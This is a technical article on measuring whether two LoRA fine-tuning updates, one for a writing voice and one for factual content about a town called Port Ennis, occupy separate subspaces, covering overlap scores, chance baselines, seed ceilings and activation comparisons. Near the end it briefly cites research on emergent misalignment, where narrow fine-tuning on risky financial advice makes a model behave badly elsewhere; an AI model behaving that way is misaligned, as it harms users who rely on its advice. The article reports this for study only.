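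Both updates have to start from the same base model. Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, studied adapters for the same task on separately pretrained image models and explain why they tend to be nearly orthogonal. An attention layer compares a query vector with a key vector through their dot product, which doesn't change if both vectors rotate together. Two models can therefore do the same computation in differently rotated coordinates, and their updates will differ by that rotation. Under assumptions that include independent, random orientations, Kawamoto and colleagues calculate a typical cosine of at most about 0.007 for a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. A low overlap between a voice adapter for one model and a content adapter for another would therefore be very weak evidence that voice and content occupy distinct subspaces.

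### The input side and the output side

A voice update and a content update can overlap on either side, on both or on neither, with different consequences.

| | Output sides overlap | Output sides orthogonal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input sides overlap | They can respond to the same activations and change the same outputs, in agreement or in opposition | They can respond to the same activations but change separate outputs |
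| Input sides orthogonal | They respond to separate components of the activations but can change the same outputs | They share no directions in this matrix |

Averaging the two scores would hide these distinctions, because an average of 0.5 could come from identical input sides and orthogonal output sides, or from moderate overlap on both.

A low overlap score is also weaker evidence of distinct updates on the input side than on the output side. Ban and Ji trained rank-8 adapters on the query matrices of Llama 2 7B, for classification and for summarisation. When the random starts differed, the A matrices had little in common even for the same task, while the B matrices overlapped more. Two naturalist adapters trained on the same sentences from different random starts would therefore have roughly orthogonal input sides, so finding the same between a voice adapter and a content adapter is weak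 evidence that voice and content are distinct.

One can also compare the output side of one adapter with the input side of another, if both lie in the residual stream. Suppose the naturalist adapter changes a matrix that writes to the stream in layer 5, and the Port Ennis adapter changes one that reads from it in layer 20. If U holds the directions the naturalist adapter writes to and V holds the directions the Port Ennis adapter reads from, then (1/k)‖UᵀV‖²_F measures how well the second adapter can read the direct effect of the first. The usual comparison would show no overlap, because the two adapters have no matrix in common. This check ignores layer normalization and whatever the layers in between do with the change.

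### Why a cosine of zero is weak evidence

The most common comparison in papers on merging adapters skips subspaces entirely. It flattens each ΔW into one long vector and takes the cosine between the two. The numerator of that cosine is the inner product of the updates, the sum of the products of their matching entries. For two matrices this sum equals tr(ΔW₁ᵀΔW₂), where the trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Substituting the factors gives

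tr(ΔW₁ᵀΔW₂) = tr(A₁ᵀB₁ᵀB₂A₂) = tr(B₁ᵀB₂A₂A₁ᵀ).

The last step moves A₁ᵀ from the front to the back, which doesn't change the trace. B₁ᵀB₂ contains the dot products between the two adapters' output directions, and A₂A₁ᵀ contains those between their input directions. If the adapters' output directions or input directions are orthogonal, the corresponding matrix is zero, and so is the inner product. A cosine clearly different from zero therefore means that the adapters overlap to some extent in both their input and output directions.

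The reverse doesn't hold, because a trace can be zero when neither matrix is zero. Let ΔW₁ have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let ΔW₂ have the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). The inner product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the cosine is zero. The updates have the same effect on the input (1, 0) and opposite effects on (0, 1). But both read from the same two inputs and write to the same two outputs, so the overlap score is 1 on both sides and the updates are not separate.

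The singular value decomposition shows where the cancellation comes from. The inner product is

Σᵢ Σⱼ σ₁ᵢ σ₂ⱼ (u₁ᵢ·u₂ⱼ)(v₁ᵢ·v₂ⱼ),

where σ₁ᵢ is the i-th singular value of the first update and u₁ᵢ and v₁ᵢ are its i-th output and input directions. Each term multiplies an output match by an input match, and the terms can have either sign. The overlap score squares the matches on one side at a time, so nothing can cancel.

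The multiplication matters even without cancellation, because a poor match on one side makes the whole term small. Pulici and colleagues work out the case where two adapters receive identical gradients (the directions in which training pushes the weights) but start from different random A matrices. If each A stays near its start, B grows in proportion to GAᵀ, where G is the gradient for the full matrix, so each update is proportional to GAᵀA. Up to scale, AᵀA is close to a projection onto r random input directions, so each update is roughly G restricted to those directions. Its squared norm is about (r/d)‖G‖²_F, where d is the length of the input. The inner product of the two updates is about (r/d)²‖G‖²_F, so their cosine is about r/d.

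With rank 16 and 4,096 inputs, that is 0.004, so two adapters that learned exactly the same thing could be nearly orthogonal as flattened vectors. Their output sides needn't be orthogonal, and would be identical if G had rank 16 or less.

Measured values are close to this. Pulici and colleagues trained a rank-8 adapter on each of 150 Wikipedia articles, changing 224 matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Across all 11,175 pairs, the mean cosine was 0.0066 and none exceeded 0.013. They calculated that identical gradients would give 0.0018, so the adapters had moved towards some shared input directions. Near-orthogonal updates can still have a lot of common structure, and the small differences between these cosines were informative. When the team ranked adapters by the distance between their updates, 71% of an adapter's six nearest neighbours came from the same subject area, such as law or medicine,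 against 16% by chance.

### How many directions to keep

For a rank-16 adapter, k can be anything from 1 to 16, and the choice can change the result. Keeping all 16 directions gives a barely used direction the same weight as the strongest one, while keeping only one or two may discard most of the update.

An update's singular values show how many directions it effectively uses. Sawada and Goyal (2026) measure this with effective rank in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*. They divide each singular value by the total to get shares pᵢ, then compute exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). Equal singular values give the full rank, while values of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.9 because the first direction dominates. In their experiments, ordinary adapters had an effective rank well below the set rank (361 out of 896 in one case). The fraction of the set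 rank in use fell as the set rank rose, and it was often lowest in late layers.

A simple rule is to keep the smallest k for which the first k squared singular values make up, say, 95% of the total. Shai and colleagues use a similar threshold for activations, and their results also show why relying on a single k is risky. They trained small transformers on sequences that combined five hidden processes, each of which should need two dimensions. During training, the overlap between the processes' subspaces fell sharply, but only for the leading two directions. The subspaces would therefore look nearly orthogonal at k = 2 but show more overlap at a larger k. It's best to choose a main value of k before looking at the results, then report the score for several others as well.

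Another approach is to weight each direction by its singular value. The share of the voice update that falls in the content update's output subspace is

‖U₂ᵀΔW₁‖²_F / ‖ΔW₁‖²_F,

where ΔW₁ is the voice update and U₂ holds the content update's output directions. For example, let the voice update have singular values of 10 and 1, with output directions e₁ and e₂. If the content update writes to e₁ and e₃, the ordinary overlap is 0.5, and 99% of the voice update falls in the content subspace. If it writes to e₂ and e₃, the ordinary overlap is again 0.5, but the share is only 1%. The measure isn't symmetric, so it needs to be reported in both directions: a small content subspace may contain most of the voice update while the voice subspace contains little of the content update.

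These weights treat every input direction as equally common. Real text favours some directions heavily, which requires a comparison of activations.

### When the leading directions are unstable

Cutting the list at k is safe only if there is a clear gap between the k-th singular value and the next. For example, the strongest direction of a matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 0.99) is the first axis. Changing both zeros to 0.01, a change of about 1%, rotates that direction by 22.5° and lowers the overlap between the old and new directions at k = 1 to 0.85. If the diagonal entries were 1.5 and 0.5, the same change would rotate it by only 0.6°. At k = 2 the overlap stays at 1 in both cases, because the two directions always span the whole plane.

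Wedin's theorem gives the general rule. Let E be the change to the matrix, let ‖E‖ be E's largest singular value, and let θ be the largest principal angle between the top-k subspaces before and after the change. In a slightly simplified form of the version that Ke Wang (2024), in *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations*, gives,

sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / (σₖ − σ̃ₖ₊₁),

where σₖ is the k-th singular value of the original matrix and σ̃ₖ₊₁ is the next singular value of the changed one. The denominator has to be positive. The same bound holds for the input and output sides, though *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) derives separate bounds for the two, since one side may be more stable than the other. *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (2014) offers a version that needs only the gap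 in the original matrix.

If the singular values of the naturalist update are 9, 8, 7.5, 2, 1.9 and so on, then k = 3 is a natural choice and k = 4 is a poor one. Keeping all 16 directions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Any other rank-16 update has a 17th singular value of zero, so the denominator is σ₁₆. If σ₁₆ is tiny, a slightly different training run could replace the last direction with an unrelated one, which would account for a sixteenth of the score.

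The theorem gives an upper limit on the rotation, so a large bound doesn't prove that the directions are unstable. Once the right-hand side reaches 1, the bound is uninformative, because a sine is never larger than 1. Ke Wang proves tighter bounds for low-rank matrices with random noise that is independent across entries, but there is little reason to think that differences between training runs have this structure.

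The bound is most useful for small changes, such as rounding the weights or stopping training 20 steps earlier. It can't establish that two seed replicates will have similar subspaces, so one has to measure their overlap. If their updates have a cosine near zero, the difference between them is larger than either update, and the bound is useless.

### Reporting many layers

Comparing two adapters typically gives a separate result for every matrix that both changed. Suppose there are 32 such matrices, and the voice and content updates have a cosine of 0.9 in layer 20 and zero everywhere else. The average is 0.03, which looks like near-perfect separation.

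Flattening the whole adapter into one vector, as Kawamoto and colleagues do, gives a different answer. This method adds up the inner products from all the layers, then divides by the norms of the two full vectors, so layers with large updates count for more. The whole-adapter cosine is 0.69 if the layer-20 updates are ten times as large as those in the other layers, and 0.0003 if they are a tenth as large. Pulici and colleagues normalise each layer before averaging, and they acknowledge that their average could hide alignment in a few large matrices.

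Both summaries are valid, but they can't replace the individual results. Two grids, one for the input side and one for the output side, would show a shared layer at once if each had one row per layer and one column per type of matrix. The size of each update needs to be shown alongside them. Each cell also needs to be compared with its own chance level. In Llama-3.1-8B, the output side has 1,024 dimensions for key and value matrices but 14,336 for some feed-forward matrices, so unrelated updates will overlap more in the key and value matrices.

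The highest of several hundred scores will be high partly by luck, so picking out the most striking cell can mislead. Pulici and colleagues faced a similar problem when they measured how well distances between updates matched distances in meaning between articles. The eight best layers, all in the final third of the network, gave a correlation of 0.318. When they chose the layers using half of the adapters and tested them on the other half, the correlation fell only slightly, to 0.296. For the naturalist and Port Ennis adapters, one could pick out suspicious layers using one pair and check them on a second pair trained from new random starts.

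## How much overlap do unrelated updates show?

An overlap score of 0.02 between the naturalist and Port Ennis updates would not be enough to show that they are almost completely separate. That is five times the score expected from two random subspaces of that size, and two adapters trained on identical naturalist texts might not score much higher than 0.02. To interpret the score, we need to compare it with the overlap between unrelated updates and the overlap between updates trained on the same texts.

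### Chance overlap

The chance overlap between two k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space is k/d. This is the expected overlap score when one subspace is fixed and the other is random, with every orientation equally likely. If P is the projection onto the random subspace, the share of a unit vector u that lies inside it is the squared length of Pu. For any d perpendicular unit vectors, these shares add up to the trace of P, which is k. Because every orientation is equally likely, each vector has the same expected share, k/d. The overlap score averages this share over k perpendicular unit vectors from the fixed subspace, so its expected value is also k/d.

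For two rank-16 updates that write to 4,096 dimensions, chance overlap is 16/4,096, or 0.0039. The typical principal angle is about 86°, and the smallest of the 16 is about 83°. For a matrix with 1,024 output dimensions, chance overlap is four times as high.

The overlap expected by chance is much higher still in small spaces. Two random planes in four dimensions have an average overlap score of 2/4 = 0.5. The two planes in four dimensions with principal angles of 30° and 90° score 0.375, so they overlap less than random planes do on average, even though the 30° angle makes them look fairly well aligned.

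Random scores also vary less as d grows. When k is much smaller than d, their standard deviation is about √2/d, which is 0.0003 for 4,096 dimensions. An overlap of 0.006 would be about six standard deviations above chance, even though 99.4% of each subspace would lie outside the other. With this many dimensions, a tiny overlap can be highly statistically significant. Among the Wikipedia adapters that Pulici and colleagues compared, even the lowest cosine, about 0.004, was 192 standard deviations above what independent random updates would give.

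Random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal, so an overlap of 0.004 between voice and content would be expected if the model kept the two apart, but also if the two updates pointed in random directions.

Updates can be nearly orthogonal even when a single shared update would work about as well. Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, trained adapters for eight image-classification tasks on seven models with the same architecture but different pretrained weights. Adapters for the same task on different models had a mean absolute cosine similarity of 0.0013. But when the team trained one adapter on all seven models at once, average accuracy rose from 59.9% to 89.3%, close to the 90.3% that the separate adapters reached. Training the adapters separately had not found this shared solution. Two fine-tunes of one model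 are a different case, but there too, low overlap doesn't rule out a shared update that would work for both.

Most real adapters overlap more than expected by chance. The Wikipedia adapters' average overlap of about 0.024 was roughly nine times the chance level for their matrices. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* similarly reports smallest angles of 45° to 71° for pairs of image tasks and 51° to 68° for pairs of language tasks. The smallest angle expected by chance between two 16-dimensional subspaces is about 75°, even in a model only 768 numbers wide.

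Very little of the excess overlap between the Wikipedia adapters came from their subject matter. Similarity between two articles explained about 1.5% of the variation in their adapters' overlap. A likelier source is a skill that all the adapters learned. With the article in the prompt, an adapter trained on a different article gave 82% of the improvement that the article's own adapter gave. When the model had to recall facts without the article, it gave 2%. So the adapters had mostly learned to extract answers from a text, which could be why they share directions. Pulici and colleagues didn't test whether the skill and the shared directions are connected.

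### Adapters from a shared random start

The random numbers in A can also create overlap. Let x be a layer's input and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Up to a constant, the gradients for the two factors are

gradient for B = g xᵀAᵀ, and gradient for A = Bᵀg xᵀ.

B is zero at the start, so the first training step changes B but not A. A's gradient stays small while B is small.

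A doesn't have to change much for the adapter to work. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear model to explain why. If A is random and frozen, the layer loses some information about its input, but B can still learn to map what remains to any output. Freezing a random B instead limits the adapter to changing the output along r random directions, whatever A learns. In the extreme case where the inputs occupy only r dimensions, almost any random A works as well as a trained one, because B can compensate exactly.

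Their experiments on RoBERTa-large, a model for classifying text, fit this account. They trained adapters on one paraphrase-detection task from five random starts, and on four different tasks from either one start or several. The A matrices were similar when they shared a start, even across tasks, and dissimilar when they didn't, even on the same task. The B matrices showed the reverse pattern, with similarity depending on the task rather than the start.

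In a later experiment with more tasks, Yin, Venkataramanan and colleagues (2025, *IPA*) trained the language model Flan-T5 on each of the 27 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, once with full fine-tuning and once with LoRA. All the adapters started from the same random initialization. After training, every A matrix was still close to its starting point, and the similarity between A matrices hardly varied across pairs of tasks. The similarity between B matrices did vary, in nearly the same pattern across tasks as with full fine-tuning.

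Yin and colleagues compared flattened B matrices. This is usually unsafe because the same update can be factored in many ways, but a shared initialization makes it reasonable. If two adapters have the same A, and its rows are roughly perpendicular and equally long (as random rows are), then AAᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The inner product of the two updates, tr(B₁ᵀB₂AAᵀ), is then roughly proportional to tr(B₁ᵀB₂), so the cosine between the B matrices is nearly the cosine between the full updates.

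Whether two adapters share a random start can therefore decide the result. If A barely moves, two rank-16 adapters that receive identical gradients have a cosine of about 0.004 if their starts are independent and 1 if they are the same. Someone who trained the naturalist and Port Ennis adapters with a library's default seed could find an input-side overlap near 1 and conclude that voice and content are entangled. Someone who changed the seed between runs could conclude that they are separate. Both results would mostly reflect the seeds rather than how voice and content are related.

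Initializing each adapter differently avoids the false overlap, but it leaves the input side nearly uninformative unless training moves A a long way. The output side is more promising, though it's less clear how task-specific it is. Zhu and colleagues found that B matrices for different tasks were dissimilar, but Ban and Ji found that they stayed relatively similar across both tasks and initializations. The two teams used different models, tasks and similarity measures, so neither result necessarily holds for a new pair of adapters.

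### Directions that many tasks share

Some directions may be useful for almost any fine-tune. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strongest version of this idea, that networks with the same architecture converge to a common low-dimensional subspace in each layer, largely regardless of task or random initialization.

In one of their main tests, Kaushik and colleagues compared 500 rank-16 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, each trained on a different instruction task. For each layer, they pooled the corresponding adapter matrices, subtracted an average, and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions with the most variation. They found most of the information in 16 or fewer directions. Without any sharing, the 500 adapters could have had up to 8,000 separate directions, more than enough to fill a 4,096-dimensional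 space.

Individual adapters projected onto the leading directions still performed well, both on tasks that had contributed to the shared subspace and on tasks that had not. Adapters rebuilt from the leftover directions did much worse.

If this is right, a voice adapter and a content adapter will overlap because they adapt the same model. But Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024), who trained the 500 adapters, had already measured sharing more directly in *Compress then Serve*, with less striking results. They looked for one set of input directions and one set of output directions that could reconstruct a whole collection of adapters, and compared the error with that for random adapters. An error of 0 means a perfect copy, and 1 means that none of the adapter is recovered.

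| Adapters in the collection | Shared directions per side | Error, trained adapters | Error, random adapters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 16 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 64 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 500 | 64 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Trained adapters do share more than random ones, but 16 directions miss most of each update. (The last row probably understates the difference, since for five of the ten test tasks the published errors for trained and random adapters are the same.)

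Projected adapters can perform well despite these errors. With 64 shared directions for 500 adapters, Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues measured an average score of 71.8 on the ten tasks, compared with 78.9 for the original adapters and 20.1 for the model without an adapter. A model can keep most of an adapter's benefit after losing most of the adapter's ΔW, so these scores are evidence that the shared directions are useful, but not that they contain most of an update.

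A shared random start could also explain part of the universal subspace. If all 500 adapters began with the same A, and A hardly moved, their input sides would share about 16 directions whatever the tasks were, because each adapter has rank 16. That closely matches the size of the universal subspace. In its simplest form, the method subtracts only one average row from every A, which would leave most of a shared start in place. The output side would not have this problem, because B starts at zero.

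Kaushik and colleagues report similar patterns for about 500 image models and 50 Llama models, but for these models they analyse whole weight matrices rather than the updates alone. Fine-tunes of the same pretrained model already share most of their weights, so these results are weak evidence about updates. Kaushik and colleagues describe their theory as motivation, not a proof of universality, and leave controlled experiments on individual factors to future work.

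Researchers comparing a voice update with a content update can check for common directions without settling the wider debate. They can train a dozen adapters on unrelated tasks, find the leading output directions those adapters share, project these out of both updates, and recompute the overlap. If it falls from 0.05 to chance, the two updates shared only the directions that most fine-tunes of that model share. The original score still belongs in the results, because the voice may also depend on directions that many tasks use.

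### The mark of the training method

Two updates can also differ because one came from LoRA and the other from full fine-tuning. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of weight matrices before and after training. They counted one of the ten strongest directions in a fine-tuned matrix as an "intruder dimension" if its cosine similarity with every original singular vector fell below a threshold.

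An intruder is a mixture of so many of the original directions that it has a low cosine similarity with each one. For example, a vector spread evenly over 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.016 with each. The intruder still lies within the span of the original directions, since together they span the whole space.

LoRA produced many intruders, at ranks up to at least 256 in Llama 2 7B and up to 16 in the smaller RoBERTa-base. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any, even at thresholds as high as 0.6 to 0.9, where a direction needs a close match to avoid counting as an intruder. A LoRA model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none and looked much like a fully fine-tuned one. So low rank seems to be part of the cause, along with the learning rate and the scaling factor α. Changing the random seed did not change the overall structure.

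Reducing the singular values of the intruder dimensions improved the model's predictions on text like its original training data, with very little drop in performance on the new task. Some of the largest directions in a LoRA update may therefore be larger than the task requires, but an overlap score still gives them full weight.

These results make comparisons across training methods unreliable. If the naturalist voice came from LoRA and the Port Ennis facts from full fine-tuning, the two updates could have very different leading directions even if they had been trained on the same text. The results can't explain why unrelated LoRA adapters overlap, because they don't show that two adapters have the *same* intruders.

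### Seed replicates as a ceiling

Seed replicates differ only in the randomness of training, so their overlap is roughly the most one could expect from two separately trained adapters, though it isn't a mathematical limit. If two replicates of the naturalist adapter overlap by only 0.06, an overlap of 0.03 between voice and content doesn't show whether the two are separate, because even training the same voice twice produces updates that look nearly orthogonal.

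The original LoRA paper compares two rank-64 adapters for GPT-3, trained from different seeds, by the leading directions of their A matrices in the 48th of 96 layers. The adapters shared some leading directions, more in the query matrices than in the value matrices, while two random matrices shared none. In a second comparison, between a rank-8 and a rank-64 adapter, the top directions overlapped by more than 0.5 but the others did not. The paper's explanation is that the top directions are the useful ones and the rest may hold mostly training noise.

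That seems to conflict with the later finding that A depends mainly on its random initialization. Both can be true if training strengthens a few useful input directions and leaves the others roughly unchanged. A score over the leading directions would then pick up the useful ones, while a score over all of A would mostly reflect the initialization. The choice of k therefore affects the ceiling as well as the voice–content score. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* reports a mean effective rank of 1.3 for the gradients of rank-16 adapters, so at k = 16 most of the directions compared could be noise.

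Ceilings also vary widely between experiments. Watanabe and colleagues found a mean absolute cosine of 0.424 between image adapters trained on the same model and task with different seeds. Their adapters had rank 16 and the matrices had 768 inputs, so the r/d estimate for identical gradients would be 0.021. The measured value is 20 times as high, which suggests the A matrices moved a long way towards the same input directions. A cosine of 0.01 between two updates would be far below that ceiling but well above the 0.0018 estimated for the Wikipedia adapters, so each experiment needs to measure its own ceiling.

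A simple adjustment places the voice–content overlap s between chance c and the seed ceiling m:

adjusted overlap = (s − c) / (m − c).

Suppose s is 0.03 and c is 0.004. If m is 0.45, the adjusted overlap is 0.06, so the voice and content updates share very little of the overlap they could. If m is 0.06, the adjusted overlap is 0.46. When m is close to c, the denominator is so small that the result is mostly noise, and it's better to report that the comparison failed. Voice and content each have a ceiling, and the lower one limits the comparison. If content replicates barely overlap with each other, there is no stable content subspace for the voice update to be distinct from.

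Averaging the updates of several replicates can raise a low ceiling, because the parts that are specific to one run partly cancel. Suppose any two replicates have a cosine of c₁. If the run-specific parts are orthogonal and equally large, the cosine between two separate averages of n replicates each is

cₙ = n c₁ / (1 + (n − 1) c₁).

With c₁ = 0.5, averaging four runs raises the cosine to 0.8. With c₁ = 0.004, it raises the cosine to only about 0.016, and reaching 0.5 would take around 250 runs per average. Averaging therefore helps when replicates already agree fairly well, but it helps little when independent starts have made the whole-update cosine close to zero. In that case it makes more sense to compare the output sides, or to use full fine-tuning, which has no random A.

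The average has to be taken over the products BA. Pulici and colleagues point out that averaging the A and B matrices separately creates cross terms that pair one adapter's output directions with another's input directions, and no trained adapter contains those pairs.

### A ladder of baselines

Other comparisons can fill the range between chance and the seed ceiling, each sharing more with the pair under test than the one before. The invented scores below show how the same voice–content overlap can mean two different things.

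| Pair compared | What it helps to isolate | Overlap, case 1 | Overlap, case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random subspaces | The effect of dimension | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Adapters trained on shuffled data | Layout, vocabulary and training settings | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Adapters for unrelated tasks | Directions that most fine-tunes use | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Same voice, other facts | A consistent effect of voice | 0.30 | 0.04 |
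| Same facts, another voice | A consistent effect of content | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Seed replicates | The randomness of training | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Naturalist voice and Port Ennis facts | The pair under test | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In case 1, adapters that share a voice or a set of facts overlap about ten times as much as the pair under test. The measure can therefore detect either kind of similarity, and it shows no more overlap in the pair under test than between unrelated tasks. In case 2, the measure can barely detect a shared voice even when there is one, so the low score in the last row is uninformative.

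Shuffling answers between prompts still lets the adapter learn the naturalist's voice, because every answer is written in it. A better control for voice assigns each training example a voice at random, so that the adapter sees the same kinds of text but no voice is consistently correct. For content, swapping the dates once only gives the adapter a new set of false facts to memorise. Drawing new dates on every pass through the data prevents it from memorising any of them.

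Two adapters trained on unrelated tasks, such as translation and arithmetic, give a stricter baseline than shuffled data because both learn something real. If the voice–content overlap is above the shuffled baseline but no higher than the unrelated one, general fine-tuning is enough to explain it. If the overlap is higher than both baselines, the two updates share something more specific, though that could still be a confound, such as the subject of Port Ennis or a preference for long sentences.

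The next two rows are positive controls, using pairs from the crossed set. If the naturalist's adapters for Port Ennis and Dunmarrow overlap no more than unrelated adapters do, the naturalist's voice has no consistent location in the weights that is detectable with this measure. Two adapters for Port Ennis set A in different voices can also share the town's name and usual vocabulary, so it is useful to add comparisons with set B to the fifth row.

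All the rows need the same k and matched training conditions. Using one seed for the voice pairs and several for the unrelated pairs would be enough to produce a convincing but false result on the input side.

The number of pairs can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each adapter in the crossed set appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so one unusual run affects eight scores. Pulici and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale, with 11,175 pairs from 150 adapters. To test whether overlap was related to article similarity, they shuffled the article labels among the adapters 10,000 times and recalculated the correlation each time.

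The crossed set allows a similar test. One shuffles the voice labels within each set of facts and counts how often the "same voice" pairs overlap at least as much as they did with the real labels. There are only 36 distinct ways to group the nine adapters under this shuffling, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/36, or about 0.03. A more convincing result would require more voices, more sets of facts, or repeated runs of every voice and fact combination with different seeds.

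## Do the two updates change the model's activations in different ways?

The naturalist and Port Ennis adapters may respond to the same passages even if their input sides are orthogonal, because activations along many input directions are correlated in real text. We have to run text through the model to find out whether the adapters respond to the same passages.

### Orthogonal adapters that respond together

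Call the r numbers in Ax an adapter's response to an input x. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, with the variance of each input number on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The covariance between two adapters' responses is

Cov(A₁x, A₂x) = A₁ΣA₂ᵀ.

If the input sides are orthogonal, A₁A₂ᵀ is zero. A₁ΣA₂ᵀ is then also zero if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that all input directions are uncorrelated and equally variable. For any other Σ, A₁ΣA₂ᵀ may be nonzero.

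Suppose the input has two numbers, the first high in old-fashioned prose and the second high in passages about the sea. The naturalist adapter reads only the first, so A₁ = (1, 0), and the Port Ennis adapter reads only the second, so A₂ = (0, 1). Each number has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.9, as it might be in a collection of Victorian travel books. Then A₁ΣA₂ᵀ = 0.9, so the responses have a correlation of 0.9 even though the two adapters read from perpendicular directions.

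The responses can also be uncorrelated when the input directions overlap. If A₂ is (−0.9, 1), the covariance is −0.9 + 0.9 = 0, but the input directions are only 48° apart and have an overlap score of 0.45.

Some training methods try to separate adapters using A₁A₂ᵀ alone. In one experiment, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trains a separate rank-16 adapter for each new fact and penalizes the squared entries of A₁A₂ᵀ to discourage the new adapter from reading the same directions as earlier ones. This penalty pushes the rows of A₁ and A₂ toward orthogonality, but it controls the correlation between the adapters' responses only if Σ is close to a multiple of the identity.

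The entries of A₁ΣA₂ᵀ also change if one doubles A and halves B, so they are a poor measure by themselves. An activation-weighted overlap avoids this problem. To compute it, one multiplies each A by Σ^½, the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ, and takes the ordinary overlap score between the row spaces of the results. In the first example, the ordinary overlap is 0 and the activation-weighted overlap is 0.81, which is the share of the variance in one adapter's response that one can predict from the other's.

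The result depends on the texts used to estimate Σ. The crossed set removes much of the correlation between voice and topic, but the correlation may return in ordinary text. It's worth computing the score on both. A high value only on ordinary text would suggest that the adapters respond together because of what people tend to write about, not because of anything the adapters share.

The size of an adapter's response also matters. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) considers a model with two active adapters. On an input h₁ from the first adapter's task, the second adapter adds an unwanted shift, B₂A₂h₁. The average squared length of A₂h₁ is tr(A₂SA₂ᵀ), where S is the average of h₁h₁ᵀ. The second adapter can therefore cause a large shift on the first task if it reads from directions in which that task's inputs are large, even if the two adapters share no input direction.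 Zhang and Zhou found that the inputs from one task typically spanned as many dimensions as the number of inputs allowed, so no choice of A₂ could avoid them all. They use this result to design a merging method that takes the data into account.

Orthogonal output sides give a stronger guarantee. The inner product of the two adapters' contributions on an input x is

(B₁A₁x)ᵀ(B₂A₂x) = (A₁x)ᵀ(B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂x).

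If B₁ᵀB₂ is zero, the inner product is zero for every x, however correlated the responses are. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) proves that, for adapters that share a fixed input side, the inner product can't exceed the strength of the output overlap times the squared length of the shared response. These results apply only to the output of a single matrix, before later layers mix the contributions.

When neither side is orthogonal, the average inner product is tr(ΔW₁SΔW₂ᵀ), where S is now the average of xxᵀ. The inner product of the flattened updates is the same expression without S, and including S can change the result a great deal. For example, the earlier pair, where ΔW₁ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) and ΔW₂ has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), has a flattened cosine of zero. If the two inputs are uncorrelated and their average squares are 9 and 1, the weighted inner product is 9 − 1 = 8. Each update has a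 weighted squared norm of 10, so the weighted cosine is 0.8, and the two updates have nearly the same effect on this text.

### Comparing two activation changes

An activation change is the difference between the model's activations with and without an adapter, on the same input:

δ(x) = h_adapted(x) − h_base(x).

At the output of the first matrix that the adapter modifies, the change in activations is BAx. Further along the residual stream, the change includes the effects of every adapted layer so far, and of the original layers that processed the altered activations. This later change is harder to trace back to the weights than the change at a single matrix, but it is closer to what determines the model's behaviour.

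Both adapters have to process the same fixed text. If each wrote its own answer, the activations would differ partly because the words differ. The token position also matters, because the last token of the prompt holds much of the information the model will use to begin its answer, and averaging over all the tokens may dilute it.

To compare the naturalist and Port Ennis adapters, one collects the activation changes for n inputs as the rows of two n × d matrices, X for voice and Y for content. There are three useful comparisons:

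1. Find the leading k directions of each matrix (the columns of V in its singular value decomposition), and compute the principal angles and overlap score between the two sets.
2. Compute the cosine between δ₁(x) and δ₂(x) for each input, and plot the distribution.
3. Compute the share of the voice change that lies in the content subspace, ‖XV₂‖²_F / ‖X‖²_F, where V₂ holds the leading k directions of Y. Then do the same with the roles reversed.

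The principal angles show whether the adapters use the same directions, but not whether they use them on the same inputs. The cosines compare the adapters one input at a time, but their average alone isn't enough because positive and negative values can cancel. The share gives more weight to large changes.

Subtracting each adapter's average change makes the third comparison a share of variance. But a voice adapter might work largely by adding the same vector to every activation, and subtracting the average would then remove most of its effect, so it makes sense to compare the average changes separately, using the cosine between them.

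Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) used similar methods to study why training a model on narrow data, such as risky financial advice, can make it behave badly in other contexts. They compared how one fine-tune changed activations on its training prompts and on unrelated test prompts. Using the mean and the 128 leading directions of the changes on training prompts, they reconstructed the last-token changes on test prompts with cosine similarities of about 0.7 to 0.9. Fine-tuning had therefore changed activations in broadly similar ways on both kinds of prompt.

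That figure is a cosine, not a share of variance, and a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to about half of the squared length. The reconstruction also includes the average training change, so a shift common to all prompts could account for much of the match. The study also tested whether test prompts that resembled the training prompts before fine-tuning changed more like them. At layer 32, this resemblance explained 84% of the variation in reconstruction quality for last-token activations but only 25% for averages over the prompt. Replacing the directions of the training prompts with random ones reduced these figures to 3% and 9%. A comparison of voice and content could use the same kind of control.

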